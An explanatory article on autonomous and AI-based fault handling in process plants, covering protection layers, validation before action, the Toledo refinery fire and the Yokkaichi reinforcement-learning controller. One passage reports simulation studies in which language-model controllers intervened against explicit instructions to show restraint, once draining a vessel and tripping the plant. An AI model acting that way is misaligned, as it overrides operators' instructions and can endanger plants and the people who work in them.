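# Human oversight of autonomous fault handling in process plants

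## How process plants handle faults today

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical plants and gas plants, make or treat fluids and bulk materials. Many run around the clock. Control-room operators run them from screens away from the pipes and vessels, while computers make most of the small adjustments that keep temperatures, pressures and levels steady. When equipment fails or drifts, an operator usually has to work out what is wrong and choose the response. Autonomous fault handling gives some or all of that work to software, and recent projects use AI for it. Human oversight is the part people keep, whether they approve each action, monitor the system or take back control.

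Operators still do most of the fault handling in process plants. Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz wrote in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* (2022) that automation could not handle most abnormal events without operators. Alhazmi, of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, described the same division of work in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026).

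### A stuck valve, layer by layer

When a chemical reaction in a tank gives off heat, cooling water can carry the heat away, and a valve sets the flow of water. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) published a simulated reactor of this kind for testing AI systems. One of its built-in faults is a cooling valve that stays nearly shut.

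The control loop reacts first. The plant's ordinary control computers, called the distributed control system, compare the measured temperature with the target value, or setpoint, and move the valve to reduce the difference. Because the valve is stuck, the controller's output rises to its maximum but the water flow doesn't change. The loop controls only this valve, so the temperature keeps rising.

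An alarm sounds when the reactor reaches a preset temperature. According to guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, its purpose is to alert operators to conditions that need timely action or assessment. Neither the alarm nor acknowledging it has any effect on the reactor. Because a single fault can set off many alarms at once, HSE wants designers to limit and rank them so that operators can keep up.

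The operator then diagnoses the fault. If the problem is too little cooling, turning up the cooling will not help. Instead, the operator lowers the feed setpoint so that less material reacts and less heat is produced, and a technician inspects the valve. The remedy depends on the chemistry. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant whose reaction absorbs heat, so the incoming feed helps keep the temperature down. The first stage of the plant's high-pressure protection therefore cuts the heating and leaves the feed running.

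Safety engineers count on an operator's response only under certain conditions. Purdue University's training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* lists these: an alarm rather than just a reading on a screen, a control room that is always staffed, a procedure that operators are trained to follow, and about 20 minutes before the hazard occurs. When these conditions are met, engineers give the response a numerical credit in their risk calculations, as they do for other layers of protection.

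An interlock is a fixed rule, in hardware or software, that blocks or forces an action under set conditions. On this reactor, an interlock might prevent anyone from raising the feed while the cooling-water flow is low. HSE uses "interlock" only for rules that block a dangerous command, and "trip" for rules that shut something down after a limit has been crossed. Many engineers, including Vyas and Mercangöz, call both interlocks. A blocking rule can keep a bad situation from getting worse, but it cannot free the valve.

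If the temperature keeps rising, the safety instrumented system takes over. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Here it would shut off the feed and open an emergency cooling supply. Its strength is that it needs no diagnosis, because the response is the same whatever the cause. However, an emergency shutdown loses production, and Alhazmi points out that it also exposes equipment to risks of its own.

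A valve can also fail to move when the safety system commands it to. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation accounts for this by recording the commanded position of a valve separately from the position it reaches. If a vent valve has lost most of its capacity, commanding it to open further does not restore that capacity. An emergency cooling supply would likewise be useless if it ran through a stuck valve. HSE asks for protective systems that are independent of the ordinary controls, and it counts the power and water that emergency cooling needs as part of the protective system.

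The relief valve comes last. It opens at a set pressure and lets material out before the vessel bursts. According to the Purdue course, it counts as protection only if engineers sized it for the scenario in question, and a valve sized for a blocked outlet may be too small for a runaway reaction. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* groups relief valves with dikes and emergency response, as measures that limit an accident rather than prevent it.

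In practice, some of these layers may be out of action. *Process Safety Beacon*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a plant where the pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed and staff had disabled the relief valves after leaks. The material in the pipes solidified if it stopped moving, so the site habitually switched off safeguards to keep it flowing. The resulting accident caused tens of millions of dollars of damage.

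Even when every layer works, the automatic ones mostly protect the plant by stopping it. Vyas and Mercangöz ran twenty fault scenarios on a hypothetical plant with the control loops and safety functions working and nobody choosing a corrective action, and eighteen ended in a plant stop. That figure depends on the faults and trip limits they chose, so it is not an estimate for industry, but it does show that the operator contributes in the minutes between the alarm and the trip, when a good choice can still save production. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, however, none of the single actions they evaluated would have kept the plant running.

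### Disturbances, foreseen faults and the rest

A disturbance is a change in feed, weather or load that healthy equipment can absorb. When Vyas and Mercangöz warmed the cooling water of their distillation column by 3 °C, the cooling valve opened from about 60% to 69%, and the pressure deviated from its setpoint by at most 0.011 bar before returning to it. A fault is a failure or degradation of the equipment itself. When the researchers cut the condenser's cooling effectiveness to a fifth of normal, the same pressure control loop ran out of cooling capacity.

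The right response to a disturbance is often to leave it alone, and AI systems have been poor at this. Alhazmi had large language models (AI programs that generate text) choose control actions at a level above the basic control loops of a simulated chemical plant. In five of the scenarios, those loops could keep the plant within its limits for 48 hours without help. The models still intervened in 40 of 60 runs, although they were instructed to show restraint and had an exact forecast of the next six hours without action. Most of these interventions did no serious harm, but one series drained a vessel and tripped the plant. A simple table of alarm rules intervened in 4 of 15 such runs, though in a larger set of scenarios it also intervened in more than half of the runs that needed no action.

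When engineers foresee a fault at the design stage, they can program a response to it, such as starting a standby pump when the main one fails. Conventional automation of this sort can be very effective. In Alhazmi's 39 main test runs, all of them upsets or changes of target with no broken valves or sensors, the plant tripped 15 times with the basic loops alone. With a fuller set of conventional controls, which an engineer named Ricker published in 1996, it never tripped and produced more than it did with any of the AI models. Ricker had described some of those controls as automated versions of what operators do in extreme conditions. Plant companies thus have a cheaper and more predictable option than AI for any problem that their engineers can list.

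The remaining problems are faults, or combinations of faults, that nobody listed in advance. Borghesan and colleagues judged fixed rule systems too rigid to cover the variety of possible upsets. People handle these unlisted faults for two reasons.

The same symptom can have several causes. A rising temperature may mean a stuck cooling valve, fouling (deposits that slow the passage of heat) or a faulty thermometer. Vyas and colleagues note that a nearly closed valve limits cooling in the same way as fouling does. The water flow helps tell them apart because it stays low with a stuck valve and runs high with fouling. If the thermometer is wrong, the reactor may be fine, in which case cutting the feed wastes production. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* that written instructions rarely capture this ambiguity.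 AI also has trouble with it. The main model in Alhazmi's study gave a correct first diagnosis in 10 of 39 runs and a correct final diagnosis in 26.

The other reason is that the necessary knowledge is scattered. Piping diagrams show what connects to what, and cause-and-effect tables list which trip closes which valves. Procedures and alarm logs hold more, and a good deal is known only to people who have run the plant for years. Operators also walk the site and notice things that no instrument measures. ACHEMA's *From control loop to learning system*, a 2026 trend report from the process industry's trade fair, found that paper, walkie-talkies and filing cabinets are still normal in many plants. Before an AI system can use any of this knowledge, someone has to collect and organize it for that one site. Vyas and colleagues consider this work the largest cost of deployment. They still want people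 to review whatever software extracts from safety-critical documents.

### How much the AI does and how much the person does

*From automated to autonomous process operations* (Baldea, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) discusses the technologies and challenges involved in making chemical plants fully autonomous. A control loop is automated rather than autonomous because it repeats a fixed calculation. Isaksson and Gamer's *Autonomous systems* gives the traditional definition of an autonomous system as one that can change its behaviour, without manual intervention, in response to "anticipated or unanticipated events", though the unanticipated ones are harder to handle.

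For any single decision, people can be involved to four degrees.

| Degree | With the stuck cooling valve | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only advises | The AI suggests a cause and a lower feed rate; the operator makes any change by hand | The feed stays as it is |
| A person approves each action | The AI prepares the new feed setpoint; the operator confirms or refuses it | The feed stays as it is |
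| The AI acts while a person supervises | The AI lowers the feed; the operator watches and can reverse the change | The feed falls |
| The AI acts alone within limits | The AI lowers the feed within a range that engineers set beforehand; nobody follows each move | The feed falls |

The important distinction is whether a person must approve each action or only supervises. If that person isn't paying attention, an AI that needs approval waits, while one that is only supervised acts anyway. People in the industry make much the same distinction when they call a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Descriptions of a system can blur it. Vyas and colleagues insist that the language model in their design never holds "execution authority", which is true in the sense that separate software checks its actions before they reach the plant. But once the software accepts an action, the action goes ahead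 without a person's approval, so their design belongs in one of the last two rows of the table above.

Published scales of plant autonomy rate a whole plant or unit. The consultancy ARC Advisory Group uses six levels. At level 0 people do everything, at level 1 computers supply information, and at level 2 control loops hold setpoints. Level 3 adds programmed responses to abnormal conditions that designers expected, with people available to handle the rest. A level 4 system makes some decisions itself. For example, it might detect that a pump is about to fail, switch to the standby and notify the staff, who repair the first pump. Level 5 may need no human intervention. Different units on one site can be at different levels.

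In *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer refined the top three levels for WIB and NAMUR, two associations of companies that use process automation. In their version, a level 5 plant runs by itself from one planned shutdown to the next. They say such a plant can cope with unexpected situations, but their example is an automatic switch to backup sensors when an instrument fails, and engineers can foresee such a failure.

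Most plants are well short of this. ACHEMA reports that most participants in a November 2025 NAMUR survey put themselves at level 2. It also cites a March 2026 report by the automation supplier Schneider Electric, in which 400 energy and chemical executives rated their organisations at 3.52 out of 5 on average. Both results are self-assessments, but the lower NAMUR result, which comes from a conference of automation users, is probably closer to what happens in control rooms.

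### Validation before action

In the designs that go furthest, a component called the validator must accept every proposed action before it reaches the plant. This is called validation before action. The validator may apply fixed rules, for example that the named valve exists and the new setpoint is within its permitted range. It may also, or instead, try the action on a digital twin, a computer model of the particular plant kept in step with its data. Rules are quick to apply but do not predict how the process will behave, so they can accept a temperature setpoint that is within range but out of reach because the cooling valve is stuck. After a rejection, the system can send the language model a reprompt, which asks again and gives the reason for the rejection. If no proposal passes, the fallback is a safe shutdown, a fixed procedure or handover to a person. A decision record keeps the proposal,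 the information behind it, the verdict and the outcome. The choice of validator can greatly affect how often the plant stops. With the smallest of four language models, Vyas and Mercangöz counted 13 plant stops in 20 scenarios without validation, 7 with fixed rules and 15 when another language model did the checking. Passing the check does not guarantee a good result. In 3 of Alhazmi's 156 AI-supervised runs, the plant tripped after a series of actions that had each passed. The validator had checked them one at a time, and the problem built up over many hours.

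### Why plant companies want to automate, and what they must settle

Staffing is the most common motive for automating fault handling. Experienced operators are retiring, and Gill and colleagues, like Isaksson and Gamer, describe a shortage of skilled people to replace them. Another motive is workload, because diagnosing a fault is demanding and operators often do it under time pressure. Borghesan and colleagues also consider algorithms faster and more consistent than operators, wherever a suitable algorithm exists. But they say that control-room reactions are not usually time-critical. The argument from speed therefore applies mainly to upsets, when, they say, operators have little time and incomplete information.

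Much of this case comes from people with a stake in it. Isaksson and Gamer work for ABB, which sells control systems and sponsored Mercangöz's post at Imperial College London from 2021 to 2025, and Mercangöz co-authored several of the works above. The shortage of operators may still be real. But these authors also acknowledge a difficulty often called the paradox of automation. As software handles more of the ordinary upsets, operators get less practice, and the few faults that still reach them are the worst ones.

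A plant company that wants AI to handle faults therefore has to work out how much the AI can reduce manual intervention beyond what good conventional control already achieves. It also has to decide what oversight people must keep, and work out whether they can still exercise it when they rarely need to. When an action passes its check and then goes wrong, the operator on shift, the plant company, or the firm that supplied the AI or the validator has to answer for it.

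## Operators in a spreading upset at the Toledo refinery, 2022

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. By then, operators had been dealing with one upset after another for almost 24 hours. The case for automation should be strongest in conditions like these. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the day from control-system records, radio traffic and interviews. Its report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), traces the fire to a small adjustment to a water valve the evening before.

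The upset could spread because the refinery's units feed one another. The Crude 1 tower separates crude oil into products. The lightest is naphtha, a flammable liquid that collects in an overhead drum. From there it can go to storage, to a hydrotreater that removes sulphur, or to the coker gas plant, which uses naphtha to wash sulphur compounds out of gas. The cleaned gas flows on to the fuel gas mix drum, which supplies the refinery's furnaces and boilers. That drum is meant to hold gas, because liquid in the fuel can put out a burner and lead to an explosion in the furnace.

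### From a water valve to a fire

At about 7:10 pm on 19 September, a control-room operator partly closed the valve that lets water out of the overhead drum, so that another unit would get more water. The water level rose, and an alarm sounded at 10:40 pm. By 11:45 pm water was spilling into the naphtha outlet, although the level instrument read only 69%. BP, which ran the refinery, had installed that instrument a few weeks earlier. With the old one, water would have spilled over only at a reading of 100%, and nobody had told the operators about the difference.

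The water disrupted the coker gas plant, which sent surges of liquid into the hydrotreater's heat exchangers. A relief valve opened at about 3:20 am. After 7 am a second one began opening and closing so violently that the pipes shook. Field operators, who work outside on the equipment, asked at 7:48 am to bypass that section. The refinery coordinator, who is in charge of the control room, agreed at 7:55, but a leak had started a minute earlier and nobody could reach the bypass valve. At 8:12 am a drain pipe broke off, and about 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped. The field operators sprayed it with water, which probably prevented a fire.

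Operators shut down the hydrotreater and bypassed the coker gas plant, but they kept the Crude 1 tower running. Storage was now the only outlet for the tower's naphtha, and the valve to storage was too small for the flows from the unstable tower. Between 10:20 am and 4:17 pm, the tower's pressure exceeded its lowest relief valve setting 11 times. The night shift took over at about 4:30 pm.

| Time | Event |
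|---|---|
| 4:56 pm | To reduce naphtha, an operator starts cutting the light crude, about a third of the tower's feed. It reaches zero about 15 minutes later |
| 5:40 pm | After a surge of vapour up the tower, the overhead drum is 89% full |
| 5:41 pm | Operators open the naphtha valve to the coker gas plant, hoping to store the excess there |
| 6:09 pm | Naphtha overflows through the open bypass line into the fuel gas mix drum |
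| 6:10 pm | The mix drum's high-level alarm sounds |
| 6:16 pm | The control room asks field operators to check the drum, and they start draining it |
| 6:20 pm | Naphtha reaches the Crude 1 furnace, which gives off black smoke |
| 6:27 pm | The refinery coordinator calls for the whole refinery to shut down |
| 6:32 pm | The Morrissey brothers, an operator and a trainee, start draining the drum onto the ground |
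| 6:38 pm | They remove the plate that seals a larger valve and open it |
| 6:46 pm | The vapour cloud ignites, probably at the Crude 1 furnace |
| 7:04 pm | An operator closes the naphtha valve to the coker gas plant |

Ordinary automation contributed to the last upset. When the operator cut the light crude, a pump sped up automatically to keep the total feed constant, and heavy crude replaced the light within minutes. The control worked as intended, but the abrupt change in composition sent the vapour up the tower.

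### More alarms than anyone could read

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle them, usually more than 10 in 10 minutes. The control desk for Crude 1 and its neighbouring units received 3,712 alarms between 6:50 am and 6:49 pm, or about 52 every 10 minutes. During the night shift, the count ranged from 24 to 281 per 10 minutes. One person normally ran this desk. A second operator had come in to help that evening, but even at the lowest count, an equal split would have given each operator 12 alarms in 10 minutes, which is still above the threshold.

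EEMUA 191, a widely used guide from an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, gives figures for alarm rates after a major upset. Its 2013 edition describes 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes as "hard to cope with" and predicts that operators will stop using the alarm system above 100. From 5:30 to 6:45 pm, the Toledo desk received 765 alarms, an average of 102 every 10 minutes.

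Under the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, an alarm system should be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant can meet the target even if one flood lasts most of a night shift. Toledo's desk was in flood less than 0.5% of the time in January and February 2022, but 69% of the time on the day of the fire. The CSB asked the society to add targets for individual floods.

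There is good evidence that the flood of alarms slowed the operators down. Dozens of other alarms arrived in the six minutes between the mix drum's first high-level alarm and the call to the field operators. One control-room operator remembered "feeling very overwhelmed". The CSB concludes that with fewer alarms the operators might have found the source of the liquid and closed the valve, which is plausible but impossible to prove. The information was on their screens, since the most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the coker gas plant to the mix drum. At 6:30 pm that alarm sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no sign that anyone in the control room acted on it.

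### Diagnosis, shutdown and work by hand

The bypass of the coker gas plant had left an open path from the plant's tower to the mix drum, but the control-room operators thought of the plant as out of service and therefore as a place to put naphtha. They also didn't know that the day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the tower, which made the tower fill faster. The CSB thinks the tower would probably have overflowed anyway, because it had done so in November 2019 with the bottom valve open. That time, operators closed the naphtha valve before any liquid reached the furnaces. BP's investigation of the 2019 overflow dealt with a different part of the plant, which had become plugged in the cold, and recommended nothing to prevent another overflow.

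The crew outside believed that the drum contained its usual non-flammable mixture of water and amine, a chemical that removes hydrogen sulphide from gas. Comparing the drum's two level instruments could have shown that it held naphtha. A radar instrument showed the drum full to the top of its range, while the other, which infers the level from the liquid's weight, stopped at about 67% because naphtha is lighter than the amine mixture. The instruments had disagreed in the same way in 2019, but BP had no procedure for interpreting the disagreement or for finding the source of the liquid before draining it. The refinery had no simulator for practising Crude 1 upsets, and one of the two operators at the desk had worked there alone for less than a month. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also cited BP for failing to correct slow-loading screens at one of the control desks.

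Between 3 and 4 pm, BP managers and engineers had discussed shutting the tower down or putting it on circulation, in which oil keeps moving through the unit without fresh feed. They decided to carry on. One participant summarized the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the CSB found no evidence that the night shift heard about these options. The night coordinator told investigators that he had "never seen it operate like that" and had no technical guidance.

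Employees had the right to stop unsafe work, and some told the CSB they had used it before. But one control-room operator saw the evening's events as a "normal upset" that the crew could bring under control. The CSB considers this right a last resort because it depends on one person going against the group during an emergency. A written limit would have been more useful. The refinery's new owner has since adopted a procedure that says when operators must shut the tower down or put it on circulation. Its pressure limit would have required them to do so before noon on the day of the fire.

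Field operators at Toledo routinely drained vessels by hand when the control room radioed that a level was high, and the level would fall. This time naphtha was flowing towards the drum at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the meter's maximum, and the closed drain line to the flare system could remove only about 9,800. The control room nevertheless told the crew to "just drain it as fast as you guys can". Nobody in the control room knew that the two men had begun releasing liquid onto the ground. When the men opened a small valve on one of the level instruments, its reading dropped to zero, and a control-room operator thought that the drum might be emptying. A nearby gas detector went off, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room.

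The CSB found that the release to the ground caused the fire. The first contributing factor it lists is BP's failure to install effective safeguards against overflow, which left the refinery relying too heavily on people.

### What an automated fault handler could have done

None of the CSB's findings concerns AI. The assessment that follows is analysis, not a finding of the Board.

The best opportunity to intervene came between 5:41 pm, when operators opened the valve to the coker gas plant, and 6:09 pm, when naphtha reached the mix drum. The right action was to close the same valve, which the control room could do remotely. Software could have detected that naphtha was entering the coker gas plant's tower and not leaving at the bottom. The alarm flood would not have interfered with this detection. At 6:06 pm an operator temporarily hid, or "shelved", the tower's two high-level alarms, but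 this would not have affected software that read the raw measurements.

However, preventing the overflow did not require AI. The original plans for the coker gas plant included an automatic function to close that valve when the tower's level was high. In 2016 a review team deleted it because they thought a relief valve was enough. The relief valve protected the tower from bursting, but it could not stop liquid from leaving through the bypass line. The CSB found that a high-level interlock on the valve would have stopped the overflow automatically.

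Closing the valve would also have been a risk, because the overhead drum would have kept filling, and liquid from it could have tripped a compressor and shut down another unit. The operators had opened the valve to prevent this. An automated handler would have needed permission to let the other unit shut down, and only the plant company could have given it that permission in advance.

At 4:56 pm, a validator with a good simulation of the Crude 1 tower might have rejected the sudden cut in light crude. The new feed took about 40 minutes to reach the tower, so there was time to run the simulation and reverse the change. A simpler option here too, which the CSB suggests, is to use controls that allow the crude mix to change only in small steps.

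Software could also have put the tower on circulation in the morning, after the first few times its pressure went too high. But BP had not set a limit that required this, and its managers chose to keep the unit running even after discussing the alternatives. A fault handler configured by BP would probably have followed the same priorities.

Other errors would have affected software as much as people. A handler that still used the old overflow point would have treated a water level of 69% as safe. It might have flagged a problem when the level stopped rising for no apparent reason, but only if its designers had included such a check. By the evening, the flow meters on the naphtha lines to storage and to the coker gas plant had both reached the top of their ranges, so the software could not have calculated exactly how much naphtha was going to each. The mix drum was nearly fifteen feet tall,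 but its instruments covered only the bottom six feet.

A digital twin that modeled only normal operation would also have been wrong about the refinery, which was running in an arrangement its own coordinator had never seen. The coker gas plant was only partly isolated, and there was liquid in pipes meant for gas. To be useful, the twin would have needed the current position of every relevant valve, including those that field operators had moved by hand, and equations that covered a flooded tower.

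It would have had even less control over the work outside. The bypass valve that might have prevented the morning's pipe failure was manual. In the evening, the control system could not have closed the openings that the two men had made in the drum. Software that relied on the level instrument they had opened would have registered the drum as emptying, as the control-room operator did. The gas detector was a better source, because its readings still reached the control room even though its alarm did not. At 6:30 pm, 16 minutes before the fire, the readings passed 10% of the concentration at which vapour can ignite. Software could have used them to call for an evacuation, but the draining continued even though the detector's own horn was already sounding near the drum.

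Automation would therefore have helped most before anyone went outside. An AI that only gave advice would have added messages to an overloaded control desk, and experiments are needed to show whether operators use such advice well. If a plant company lets software act, field operators need to tell the control room before they open equipment, and that information needs to reach the software too.

### Fewer alarms instead of more software

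Alarm redesign is a cheaper remedy that needs no AI. Engineers remove alarms that require no action and stop the remaining ones from repeating. They can add a deadband, for example, which keeps an alarm from clearing and sounding again until the measurement has moved well back from the limit. They can also suppress alarms from equipment that is shut down. Toledo already used some of these methods. The CSB believes that using them more fully would have made the alarm flood manageable and that operators could then have stopped the naphtha.

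Fixing a few bad alarms would probably not have been enough. Six alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 in the last 75 minutes. Without those six, the desk would still have received about 54 alarms every 10 minutes, more than five times the flood threshold.

A recent project at Petromidia, Romania's largest refinery, went much further. Operators there had routinely faced alarm floods, and some alarms stayed on throughout normal running. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026), engineers used software from Emerson, a supplier of control systems, to find the worst alarms and test changes to their limits, priorities and suppression. Emerson claims that this cut alarm volumes by more than 95% and brought alarm rates within the EEMUA 191 recommendations. The same percentage cut at Toledo would have left about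 five alarms every 10 minutes in the final 75 minutes. But Emerson's figure is for total volume, much of which may have been nuisance alarms on ordinary days, and removing most of those would not necessarily prevent a flood when several units fail together.

Judging alarms by how often they sound is also risky. At Toledo, the most frequent alarm of the evening was the best clue to where the liquid was coming from. An engineer who deleted the most frequent alarms might have removed it. A deadband would have stopped the repetition while keeping the alarm on the screen.

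Toledo's new owner has since revised its alarm policy to include the EEMUA guidance for upsets. It now tracks alarm floods daily as well as monthly and reviews each case where a desk receives more than a set number of alarms in 10 minutes. The CSB has closed its recommendation on the subject. These changes should give operators more time to think during the next upset. But on the night of the fire, even a short, accurate alarm list would not have given the night shift a limit at which to stop the tower, or shown the men at the drum that the liquid was naphtha.

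## AI valve control at the Yokkaichi distillation column

Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, used to adjust the same two valves about every 15 minutes, day and night. Since 2022 an AI controller has adjusted them while the operators watch. The work was routine and, unlike the Toledo upset, not urgent, but the controller acts directly on the plant without anyone approving each adjustment.

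The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned it until April 2022, when it sold this part of its business to the ENEOS group. The plant company is now ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which supplied the plant's distributed control system, built the AI.

### Why operators moved the valves by hand

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. At Yokkaichi, butadiene and the substances mixed with it have similar boiling points, so small changes in the column can spoil the product. The column gets its heat from steam, which is expensive, and from other processes' waste heat, which is cheap but varies. Operators tried to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the product within specification and the liquid in the column at a steady level. Rain, snow and changes in the feed kept upsetting the balance.

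An ordinary control loop uses PID control, which adjusts a valve according to the size, duration and rate of change of the gap between a measurement and its setpoint. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID control works poorly when several outside influences change at once. Advanced process control (APC) adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and sends new setpoints to the loops. Yokogawa says APC is weak at handling rapid vaporisation, large changes in composition and changes in the equipment.

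Yokogawa sells the AI alternative to conventional control, so the plant's own experience is better evidence. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a set of interviews, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the control system and with advanced process control (APC). They don't say how thorough those attempts were. Thoroughness matters because a well-designed set of conventional controls did better than the AI models in Alhazmi's simulations. The companies compare the AI's results at Yokkaichi only with manual control.

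ENEOS Materials chose the column because it still needed frequent operator action, had a clear objective and produced useful data. The company did not want to replace conventional controls that worked well. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production technology department, gave these reasons at a Yokogawa user conference in 2026, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa.

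### Learning on a simulator

The controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually finds a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that earns a high total score. Here the actions were new settings for the two valves. Trial and error on a working column would be dangerous, so the team built a simulator of the plant and trained the program in it.

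Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It grew out of a method for training robots with many moving parts. Reinforcement learning often needs a huge number of trials, partly because there are so many possible combinations of actions. If ten valves can each move in five ways, there are almost ten million combinations but only 50 individual moves. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a closely related algorithm that reduces this problem by splitting up the actions. It also uses a kernel approximation, which keeps the calculation manageable when there are many measurements, and dynamic policy programming, which keeps the learning stable when there are few samples.

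FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials, according to its co-inventor Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022). That makes training quick, but training is a small part of a project like Yokkaichi, which took 18 months from its start in August 2020 to the end of the first long run. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, criticise APC in *Smart control, real impact* for typically taking seven to eight months to implement.

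The score can also include penalties. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa says that engineers define boundaries for the controller and penalise it for moving away from the desired result. A penalty makes a bad move less likely but not impossible. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints (limits a controller must never break) a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control. A plant company therefore also needs limits outside the AI.

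### From suggestions to direct control

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa gave the AI control of the valves in stages.

| Stage | What the AI did | Who moved the valves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator training | Learned by trial and error | Nobody; the valves were simulated |
| Engineering review | Produced settings that engineers compared with plant data | Operators, as before |
| Manual entry, for six months | Suggested settings | Operators, who typed in the settings they accepted |
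| Direct control, from January 2022 | Set the valves within fixed limits | The AI; operators could switch it off |

In the engineering review, the team used past operating data to check whether the AI's control was stable and what it did when problems occurred. They repeated the check with live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the AI's behaviour was hard to explain, or the energy saving was unclear, the team went back to training the AI. Past data can show which settings the AI would have chosen during an old upset, but not how the column would have responded to them.

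Manual entry tested the settings on the real column while a person still had to act on each one. If operators received suggestions every 15 minutes for the six months, they dealt with about 17,500 of them. Sakura said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. The companies do not say how many suggestions operators refused, or whether the refusals were right. This information would help another company decide how long this stage needs to last.

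The next stage removed operator approval, without an intermediate stage in which the software prepared each change and an operator confirmed it. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal operation through the distributed control system. The plant company's staff assessed the safety of the arrangement themselves, and the project included a plan for AI malfunctions.

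The companies do not describe simulating each valve move at run time, a check that some designs based on language models require. Safety at Yokkaichi depended on testing the controller beforehand and then restricting it. This approach is reasonable for two valves with known working ranges, but adequate limits would be much harder to write for an AI that could operate any valve on a site.

### Thirty-five days, then four years

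The AI controlled the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies had set a target of at least 30 days, and the run ended because the plant was due for its annual maintenance. Sakura said operators never took over manually and no product was outside specification. Yokogawa's summary at the time was slightly more cautious: "basically, no human intervention was required".

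The main benefits of AI control were lower energy use and less work for operators, rather than better product quality. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, wrote in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the column had already produced good butadiene most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets.

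The AI resumed control in April 2022, after the maintenance, and ran for almost another year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Over that year, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C and the feed composition changed daily. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40% less steam than operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level manually. The saving therefore applies to this column and not to the whole plant. The company gives it only as a percentage, so it is difficult to judge how much money or fuel the project saved.

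Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the AI model was changed after the plant was modified. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after modifications during a routine shutdown, and Donepudi and colleagues say it needed no retraining. But the interviews with plant staff describe a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the maintenance. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns. Until that is clear, a plant company should not assume it can modify its equipment and keep the old model without retesting it.

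By 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance. Sakura reported no problems related to the model in that time. This is stronger evidence than the 35-day run, because the plant company could have gone back to manual control at any time.

### How much work the AI saved

Adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would take 96 rounds a day, or 3,360 over the 35 days. Each round could involve both valves, so operators avoided up to 6,720 separate valve settings. Gopalakrishnan gives the interval as 10 to 15 minutes, and adjusting every 10 minutes would take 5,040 rounds over the same period. At one round every 15 minutes, operators would avoid about 140,000 rounds over four years of continuous use, minus those that would have fallen during plant shutdowns.

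The companies don't say how long a round took. If it took one minute, the AI saved 96 minutes a day, which is useful but not enough to remove an operator from the shift. The interruptions may have mattered more than the time, because an operator would have had to return to these valves 48 times in a 12-hour shift, whatever else was happening.

The companies report that the AI lightened operators' workload, but they do not report a smaller crew. Kanokogi said in 2022 that people were still needed to monitor the plant from the control room, as they are with PID control and APC. Operators also still had some work to do on the column. Plant staff said in the interviews that the AI kept the level within 5% of its target, and that narrowing this to about 2% would reduce operators' workload further.

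The project also created work for engineers at both companies, who built the simulator, reviewed the AI's behaviour and met online every week. Gopalakrishnan estimates that a new installation takes one to two years. That effort is more likely to be worthwhile for a column that needs attention every 15 minutes than for equipment that needs it once a week.

### Asking permission to stop the AI

During the 35-day run, operators telephoned one of the production staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it operated the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The companies do not report what the operators were told, but the AI stayed on.

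The operators were able to stop the AI, but evidently some doubted that they were allowed to. The trial gave them a reason to hesitate, since stopping the AI could have ended a run that had to last 30 days to count as a success. Toledo had a similar problem, where employees had the right to stop unsafe work but using that right meant going against the group.

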